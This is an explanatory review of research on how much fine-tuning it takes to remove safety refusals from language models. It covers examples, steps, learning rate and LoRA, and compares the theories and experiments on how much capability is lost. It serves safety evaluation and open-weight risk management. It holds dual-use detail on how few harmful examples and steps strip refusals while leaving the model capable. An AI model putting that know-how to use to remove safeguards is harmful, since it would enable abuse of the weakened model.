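# How the amount of fine-tuning affects safety removal and capability loss in language models

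## What counts as a dose of fine-tuning, and what it is measured against

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it on far less data to behave as an assistant. This second stage usually includes examples that teach the model to refuse to help with fraud, violence and other harm.

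Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own documents or tone, but it can also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. In safety-removal fine-tuning, someone does this deliberately by training the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing. Benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data for an ordinary purpose, can weaken refusals unintentionally. In both cases, the important measures are how much training it takes to weaken refusals and how much general ability the model loses. The amount of training, or dose, has no single unit. Researchers describe it by the number of examples, epochs and steps together with the learning rate, so two studies that both report "a hundred examples" may have trained their models very differently.

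### How a model learns to refuse

*Llama 2* (2023) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models for safety. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe answer that the model should give. Meta fine-tuned the model on these pairs and, after a few thousand of them, switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several of the model's answers to a prompt and picked the safest. Meta trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices, and further trained the chat model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. An early version wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when prompted for one, but after the safety training the model declined and explained why.

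In one experiment, Meta held the helpfulness data at about 0.9 million samples and raised the safety data in stages from zero to about 0.1 million. Safety scores rose sharply while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they are coarse measures, but they suggest that a developer can add refusals without much disturbing the rest of the model. They don't show whether someone else can remove those refusals with as little disturbance.

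*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making around 5% of the training examples refusals is often enough to get safe answers to around 95% of toxic prompts. The change these examples make to the model may be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training mostly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests this happens because, once an answer has opened as a refusal, the rest of the refusal is already likely, so the model learns little from the later tokens and the training concentrates on the opening.

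*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. A model trained this way will respond to some risky requests without refusing or doing harm, so counting refusals can understate its safety.

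### What supervised fine-tuning does to the weights

In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model becomes more likely to produce $y$ after $x$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as minimising the negative log-probability of the target answers. Token by token, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

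$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the same answer. A target token to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the loss. At 90% it adds about 0.1. Minimising the loss is the same thing as maximising the likelihood of the target answers.

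Nothing in this formula refers to safety, so the model learns to refuse or comply depending on which the target answers do. The formula doesn't protect the model's other abilities either, so the loss can fall while the model gets worse at arithmetic or French. In the safety-removal runs of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), for instance, the loss covered only the tokens of the harmful answers, and the researchers added no harmless data that might have preserved the model's other abilities.

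### Examples, epochs, steps and learning rate

An example is one prompt with its target answer. Training software rarely processes the whole set at once. It takes a batch of examples, computes from that batch how each weight should change to lower the loss, and updates the weights. One such update is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With $N$ examples, a batch size of $B$ and $E$ epochs,

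$$\text{steps} = E \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{B} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, because the last batch of an epoch may be only partly full.

Two studies from 2023 show that, under this formula, "a hundred examples" can mean different numbers of steps. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, in batches of ten, for five epochs. These runs took 5, 25 and 50 steps, and the 5-step run was enough to remove many of the model's refusals. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 100 examples with a batch size of 128. The batch was larger than the dataset, so each epoch was a single step. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained for 25 steps and the 13-billion-parameter models for 15.

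| Run | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Examples processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, smallest | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Qi and colleagues, middle | 50 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 250 |
| Qi and colleagues, largest | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Yang and colleagues, 7B models | 100 | 128 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Yang and colleagues, 13B models | 100 | 128 | 15 | 15 | 1,500 |

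Of the two runs that fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on 100 examples, one took twice as many steps but processed a fifth as many examples, counting repeats. The number of steps alone is not an adequate measure of dose either. The 50-example run of Qi and colleagues and the 25-epoch run of Yang and colleagues both took 25 steps, but each step in the second used ten times as many examples.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary fine-tuning, where the numbers are larger. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples for one epoch with batch sizes from 8 to 64, which gives 625 steps at the smallest batch size and 79 at the largest. Their four datasets, all from real business tasks, also differed by a factor of 18 to 23 in the number of answer tokens per example. Because the loss is a sum over answer tokens,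 an example with a two-line answer and one with a two-page answer are hardly equal doses of fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* therefore records how many answer tokens the model has trained on as well as the number of steps.

That leaves the learning rate, the multiplier that sets how far each step moves the weights. In the simplest method, a step subtracts from each weight the learning rate times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Most current training uses an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the slopes before multiplying them by the learning rate. Fifty steps at a tiny rate may barely change a model, while too high a rate can badly damage it. O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs, and all 38 that failed to improve on the starting model used the highest rate they tried for LoRA, a training method that needs fewer computing resources. The rate also usually changes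 during a run, so a single published figure may describe only the peak. Yang and colleagues kept theirs constant, whereas O'Neill and colleagues mostly let it decay along a cosine curve.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning allows every weight in the model to change. For a large model that takes a great deal of memory, and many people who customise models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Where such a matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

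$$W + BA$$

in which $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the product is zero and the model begins exactly as it was.

The number $r$ is the rank, and it is normally far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 4096 × 8 numbers in $B$ and 8 × 4096 in $A$, which makes 65,536, or about 0.4% of the total. At rank 64 the share is about 3%. The product $BA$ is a full-sized matrix and can change every entry of $W$, but at rank 8 all its columns are mixtures of the same eight directions, so the change cannot be as varied as full fine-tuning allows. Adding $BA$ to $W$ after training produces an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original.

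LoRA also complicates the comparison of doses, because each training step updates $A$ and $B$, which affect the model only through their product. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Two runs with the same examples, epochs, steps and learning rate are therefore far from equal doses if one uses LoRA and the other uses full fine-tuning. A scaling constant, conventionally $\alpha$, also multiplies the product. Hu and colleagues note that adjusting $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adjusting the learning rate, so a study that reports the rank but not $\alpha$ doesn't fully specify the dose.

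### Refusal and capability

Researchers measure how the dose affects two outcomes. One is whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which they commonly score in three ways.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Yang and colleagues measured it on 200 questions from three subject areas kept out of the training data. They sorted the answers first by rule and then by hand, because a model sometimes objected and then answered anyway.

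A harmfulness rate is based on what the answers contain. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate counts only answers rated 5. Other studies use different thresholds, so a 50% rate in one paper may not be equivalent to a 50% rate in another.

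Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many answers which avoid refusing are useless to the person asking. Their StrongREJECT test has 313 forbidden prompts. A judge model decides whether each answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is on five-point scales, which then become numbers from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

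An answer rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.625. A refusal scores 0. Fluent nonsense also scores 0 or close to it, although it would lower the refusal rate just as a real answer would.

The other outcome is capability loss, which researchers measure as the drop in a model's scores on harmless tests from before to after fine-tuning. The long-standing choice is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. People without special training, recruited online, got 34.5% right, and the estimate for experts was about 89.8%. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost all the ability MMLU tests would still score about 25% by guessing.

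By 2024 the leading models had similar, high scores on MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removed easy and faulty questions, added harder ones and raised the number of options to as many as ten. The new test has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, and random guessing scores about 10%. It also requires more reasoning. Writing out intermediate steps considerably improved GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro but not on MMLU. A fine-tuned model that still recalls facts but reasons less well might therefore score as well as before on MMLU but worse on MMLU-Pro.

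Neither test shows whether the model can still hold a conversation or follow instructions. Yang and colleagues added tests of mathematics, general reasoning, common sense, reading comprehension and other languages, and compared answers to everyday requests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied on MMLU-Pro for their main results after checking it against tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its score on each of the other tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. They count a model as successfully tampered with only if its safeguards weaken while its general capabilities largely survive. Without the second condition, a model that agreed to every request but was too damaged to help with any of them would count as dangerous.

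### Who needs the answer

Developers who publish a model's weights have the most at stake, because they cannot take the weights back or patch copies that people already hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. It also argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, a developer can at best make the necessary dose burdensome, and needs to know how large that dose is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires any safeguard inside an open-weight model to survive adversarial fine-tuning. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity,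 to see what an adversary might get out of it.

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service keep the weights and train on data that customers upload, so they can limit the dose directly. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering or planning such customisation at the time. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the number of epochs was the only training setting they could choose. Providers also have to worry about customers who mean no harm. *DataShield* (2026) found that benign fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but makes it more compliant in general, so screening uploads for harmful content will not catch the problem.

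Evaluators have to decide how much fine-tuning to try before they call a safeguard sound. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that studies of harmful fine-tuning typically stopped at 250 steps or fewer for full fine-tuning and at 2,000 to 2,500 for LoRA. *A Few Steps Further* ran each of its 96 trials for 3,375 steps and tested the model at an average of 21 points per trial, each time on 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 capability questions. An evaluator who stops at 250 steps can't tell whether a safeguard that has held so far would fail well before 3,375.

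## Theory: why refusals might go before capabilities do

Nothing in the fine-tuning loss protects refusals or other abilities, so it isn't obvious that training should remove refusals before it damages anything else. Most explanations of why it might are geometric. In these explanations, refusals are more sensitive than general ability to changes in the weights, so they fail first as training changes the weights.

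### The curvature argument

Suppose that $L$ measures how badly a model does at one thing, such as refusing harmful requests, and that earlier training has brought the weights to a point $\theta^*$ where $L$ is at a minimum. Fine-tuning on something else then moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the rise in $L$ comes mainly from the second-order term:

$$L(\theta^*+\Delta\theta)-L(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

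The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, and describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. Moving a distance $a$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a^2$.

In an invented example, the curvature is 100 for safety and 1 for capability, and the displacement is 0.1. The safety loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 and the capability loss by ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005. Tripling the displacement multiplies both increases by nine, to 4.5 and 0.045, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1. If refusals collapse once the safety loss has risen by 0.5, removing them raises the capability loss by only 0.005. In a sturdier model whose refusals held until the safety loss had risen by 4.5, removing them would raise the capability loss by 0.045, nine times as much.

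Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, use this approximation to explain why models forget safety training, and add an upper bound:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(H)$ is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Forgetting therefore depends on how sharp a minimum the earlier training reached and how far the later training moves the weights. A larger dose, whether from more steps or a higher learning rate, usually moves them further.

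The approximation breaks down when the weights move far enough for higher-order terms to matter. It also assumes that the weights start at a minimum of the loss. A chat model may be close to a minimum for the refusals its developers trained into it, but nobody trained it to a minimum of its loss on MMLU, so a small change in the weights could even improve its MMLU score. Refusal rate also doesn't change in proportion to loss. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 99% to 60%, the loss rises, but a model that always picks the most likely opening still refuses every time. Slightly more training can then make the refusals disappear all at once.

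The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights also matters. Each harmful training example makes a compliant answer more likely and a refusal correspondingly less likely, so training pushes directly against refusal from the first step. A random move would barely affect refusals. If refusals were sensitive to 20 directions in a 7-billion-parameter model, those directions would receive on average about three billionths of the move's squared length.

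In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive how fast safety loss should grow with training time $t$, which for plain gradient descent is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. With harmful data, the fine-tuning gradient should overlap with the safety-sensitive directions from the start. Displacement along those directions then grows in proportion to $t$, and the safety loss in proportion to $t^2$. With benign data, the gradient may start almost at right angles to those directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path towards them. In that case, displacement grows at least as fast as $t^2$ and the safety loss at least as fast as $t^4$. If growth followed $t^2$ and $t^4$ exactly, doubling a short training time would multiply the safety loss by 4 with harmful data and by 16 with benign data.

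The fourth-power law applies to early training and requires strong enough bending. If the gradient initially has a small overlap $\varepsilon$ with the sensitive directions and the bending has strength $\gamma$, the weighted displacement is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2 - \varepsilon t$, minus a third-order term. This bound is negative until $t$ passes $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the very first steps.

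Springer and colleagues' main experiments test other parts of the theory, so they don't plot safety loss against training time. They measured curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian using gradients, and calculated how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along the directions that were sharp for safety. In full fine-tuning of two small models, this overlap score mostly separated the datasets that did the most damage from those that did less. The exception was a set of 100 everyday instructions, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues conclude that degradation is unavoidable, but in their own table, LoRA training on two of the three benign datasets only changed LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 1.10, on a scale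 from 1 to 5.

### Is safety really sharper?

Ung and colleagues tested the link between curvature and forgetting by training the base version of Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then a capability task, or the reverse, for 100 steps each. When the model learned BBQ, a set of questions testing for social bias, and then grade-school science questions, its accuracy on BBQ fell by 43 percentage points. When it learned them in the opposite order, its accuracy on the science questions fell by 1 point. The minima for BBQ and for a toxicity-labelling task were much sharper than those for the capability tasks, and across tasks, sharper minima correlated with more forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.85, meaning that a fitted line accounted for 85% of the variation).

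However, none of these tasks required the model to refuse a request. Ung and colleagues avoided the chat version of the model because its refusals would have interfered with their measurements. Their third safety task was the closest in form to refusal, since the model had to write a free reply after someone objected to an unsafe remark. That task did not have an especially sharp minimum, and the model forgot little of it, losing 0.8 to 4.4 points.

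In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient that a single refusal example produces in each weight matrix and used singular value decomposition to split it into independent directions, ranked by size. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in which a matrix has thousands of such directions. The 20 largest held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). The directions also overlapped heavily with those from a batch of safety examples, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why one safety example can repair a fine-tuned model.

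Some of this concentration would appear whatever the example was about. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so a short example can only produce a low-rank gradient. Testing the curvature argument therefore requires a comparison with capability. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using the Fisher matrix. The sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, and the top five directions accounted for 66% and 52%. On this evidence, curvature is moderately more concentrated for refusals than for science questions, but refusals also resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do.

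Guo and colleagues also found that training a model on about 10,000 refusals made its safety curvature flatter, by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. This counts against the simple version of the argument, which needs refusals to sit in a sharp minimum before fine-tuning begins. Subsequent fine-tuning on 100 benign examples made the final layers sharp again. In one part of the last layer, curvature rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues infer that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from the model's recognition of harm to its output.

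I would be a natural mistake to read too much into the flattening.

When a model gives a refusal a probability close to 1, the loss on that refusal has almost no gradient, so any curvature measure computed from gradients also shrinks. The flattening may mostly reflect that the model had learned its refusals well, and the later sharpening may mostly reflect that it had begun to lose them.

In the same experiments, fine-tuning also reduced general ability, by an amount that differed between models. After five epochs on 100 everyday instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 75.4% of harmful requests unsafely, up from 6.2%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Since guessing earns 25%, the model lost nearly a third of its score above chance. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct better. Its unsafe answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%,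 while its MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 69.7%.

### Shallow alignment and the refusal direction

Refusals could also be easy to remove because safety training mostly alters the opening of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found this pattern by comparing aligned models with their unaligned base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The opening also appears to largely determine whether an answer is safe. When the researchers forced base Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a stock refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

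Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64 raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A safe model gives the first words of a compliant answer a very low probability, so those tokens have the highest loss and produce the largest gradients. The model's predictions also changed most at those positions. A training objective that restrained changes to the predictions for the first tokens made refusals more durable, which suggests that changes to these early predictions help cause the loss of refusals.

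Shallowness seems to depend on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, staged training raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure. This deeper suppression helped against attacks that write the start of the answer for the model. These results don't show whether staged training also increases the amount of fine-tuning needed to remove refusals.

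Another group of explanations concerns activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction among these activations mediates refusal. More recent work describes several related directions that form a cone. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked such a cone while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated the original refusal directions progressively less, the directions themselves shifted, and unsafe answers increased at the same time. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of refusal. But any training that stops a model from refusing should weaken the activations associated with refusal, so the timing can't establish which change causes the other. If refusal does depend on so few directions, even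 a low-rank LoRA update should be able to suppress it. Experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning can test this prediction.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overrides the model's internal representation of harm without erasing it. Their most direct evidence is that the internal signal for refusal still rose through the layers after benign fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence because the model converts the final layer's activations almost directly into its next token, so copying them comes close to copying the answer.

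Starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one of the fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence that safety training survived fine-tuning, because a similar phrase also worked on base Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

A small set of sensitive directions lets fine-tuning remove refusals with little capability loss only if capability doesn't depend on the same directions. In the invented example, raising the capability curvature from 1 to 50 along the direction of movement would increase the capability lost in removing refusals from 0.005 to 0.25.

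Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in the weights of five models of up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. The directions captured the same share of the weight change from both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should have captured more of the change from harmful training. Changes along these directions had unusually large effects, but they improved maths as well as increasing harmfulness.

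Ponkshe and colleagues next mixed harmful examples into the maths data and tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. The main directions of the weight changes overlapped most between maths training and harmful training. If safety had its own subspace, the greatest overlap should have been between harmful training and alignment. They conclude that *any* training has a large effect in these main directions.

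This is good evidence against defences that try to isolate a safety subspace. It is weaker evidence that removing refusals must damage capability, because the experiments measured harmfulness after harmful training and maths accuracy after maths training, with no reported results for maths accuracy after purely harmful training. Some of the harmful training runs also removed little safety. The smallest Qwen model's harmfulness score rose only from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. The curvature argument depends on the directions in which refusals are most fragile, and these need not be the directions in which alignment moved the weights most.

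Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety region in the activations either, but they examined the last generated token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. The activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless content, while the activations at ordinary generated tokens did so much less well. Safety may therefore be concentrated and readable at certain tokens while still sharing most of its weights with the model's other abilities.

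### Laws of forgetting

Research on the capability side has tried to predict how much a model forgets from the training it receives. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256, either on general instructions or on recent news articles. The measure of forgetting, $L_f$, was how poorly the fine-tuned model's predictions on Wikipedia text matched those of the original. It rose in a nearly straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell. For the instruction data, each drop of 0.1 in the fine-tuning loss came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting. In terms of the number of trained parameters $P$ and steps $N$, the fitted law has the form

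$$L_f(P,N) = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

where the other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. Forgetting rises with more steps or more trained parameters, quickly at first and then more slowly. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early cannot avoid forgetting for a given level of performance on the new task.

The law gives little information about the smallest amounts of fine-tuning, because Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 steps, each of which used 32 examples. Full fine-tuning on harmful data removed most of the same model's refusals in six steps. The measure is also stricter than a capability test, because a model's answers can change without getting worse on average. After 200 steps on the instruction data, accuracy on a set of hard science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model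 gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions.

Kalajdzievski's two datasets also damaged different things. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions, compared with 24 after training on the news articles and 16 after training on the general instructions. Reasoning deteriorated substantially with the news articles and much less with the general instructions. Because the order of loss depended so much on the data, the direction in which the data push the weights must matter as well as fixed curvatures.

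Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a predictor that takes account of this. They measure how far the fine-tuned model's answers have moved from the original's on the new task, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

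Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. A quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, and 71% in a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, chemistry or tool use. The size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting. This counts against any argument based only on how far the weights move, but not against the full curvature formula, in which a large change along flat directions raises the loss only slightly.

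*Retaining by Doing* is less encouraging about the predictor.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and the drop on other tasks across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Neither paper's evidence settles what happens with refusals. A model that goes from refusing harmful requests to answering them has drastically changed its answers on the new task, so the divergence rule seems to predict considerable forgetting. But if nearly all the change is in the opening tokens of one kind of answer, the effect on arithmetic or history could be much smaller.

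### What each account predicts about a low-cost range

The theories differ on whether there is a range of fine-tuning amounts that would remove most refusals but leave capability almost intact, and on how wide that range would be.

| Account | Predicted cost of removing refusals | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper curvature for safety | Small at first, then growing with the square of the distance moved | Capability falls as early as refusals do, even with harmful data |
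| Shallow alignment | Very small, because a few steps change the opening tokens | Refusals persist after compliant openings have become likely |
| Shared directions | Potentially substantial, because harmful training disturbs weights that other abilities use | Refusals disappear while a broad set of capability scores stays level |
| Power law in steps and parameters | Some forgetting from early on, rising fastest at the start | Predictions on ordinary text stay unchanged while the fine-tuning loss falls |
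| Divergence on the new task | Set by how far the answers move, whatever the number of steps | Runs with equal divergence lose very different amounts of capability |

The curvature and shallow-alignment accounts both imply that harmful data should remove refusals with little capability loss over a wider range of fine-tuning amounts than benign data. Harmful examples train directly against refusals, while benign ones may have to change the weights a lot before refusals fail, which can reduce capability. The large MMLU loss that Guo and colleagues measured in Llama after benign fine-tuning is consistent with this. A proper test has to vary the amount of harmful data and measure refusals and capability in the same runs, including several times in the first few dozen steps.

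## Experiments that vary the number of examples

The most direct way to vary the amount of fine-tuning is to change how many harmful examples a model trains on. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 with Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. They drew 10, 50 or 100 examples from an existing collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers and checked by hand that every example was harmful. Each model trained on its set for five epochs and then answered the same 330 test requests, none of which appeared in the training data.

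| Model | Measure | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average score (1 to 5) | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Average score (1 to 5) | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached a plateau by ten examples, meaning that further examples made no appreciable difference to the outcome. Its three rates correspond to 293, 287 and 303 requests out of 330, and in a test of that size a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about three points either way. Llama's rates correspond to 165, 265 and 264 requests, so its curve was still climbing after ten examples and had flattened by 50. Only three dataset sizes were tested, so the results can't show whether it flattened at 15 examples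 or at 45.

One likely reason for the difference is that the two models got different amounts of training from ten examples. Llama's run took only five steps, which may have been too few. OpenAI's service set the batch size for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its run could have taken anywhere from 5 to 50 steps. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the same Llama model was trained on 100 harmful examples, and its harmfulness rate was still rising rapidly between the second step and the sixth, when it reached 87.9%. A run that stops during such a rise will show only part of the effect, however good its examples are. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have had weaker refusals to begin with, or a higher learning rate. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

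The content of the examples matters far more than their number. When Qi and colleagues trained two models for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions, the harmfulness rate reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for Llama. Training on ten harmful examples raised both rates much more.

### Harm of kinds absent from training

Yang and colleagues extended the range upwards, training Llama-2-13B-Chat on 50, 100, 500 or 2,000 harmful examples. They tested it on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, categories they had excluded from every training set. The original model refused every question. After training on 50 examples it refused 7%, after 100 it refused 0.5%, and after 500 or 2,000 it refused none.

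Most of the collapse therefore happened below the smallest number of examples that Yang and colleagues tried. The step from 50 to 100 examples is still informative because both sets fit into a single batch of 128. If both runs lasted the same number of epochs, they also took the same number of steps, so the extra examples removed the last few refusals. But Yang and colleagues report the number of epochs only for their 100-example runs. They had also checked and corrected the 100-example set by hand, so better data could explain the difference just as well as more data could.

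A cleaner test of variety kept the number of examples at 100 and changed how many categories of harm they covered. An automatic harmfulness score rose from 0.0138 with two categories to 0.0153 with ten. More variety made the answers somewhat more harmful, but two categories were enough for most of the effect.

### Newer models

Later models have not proved much more resistant. In May 2026, Asif and Amiri evaluated RefusalGuard, a training method meant to protect refusals, with a ten-example stress test. For comparison, they also gave five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 2 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary LoRA training on ten synthetic harmful examples. On three public sets of harmful requests, all five then had refusal rates between 21% and 33%. In the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model refused only about three or four percentage points more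 often than the smaller one. They tried no other number of harmful examples, so the results don't show how refusal rates change as that number grows.

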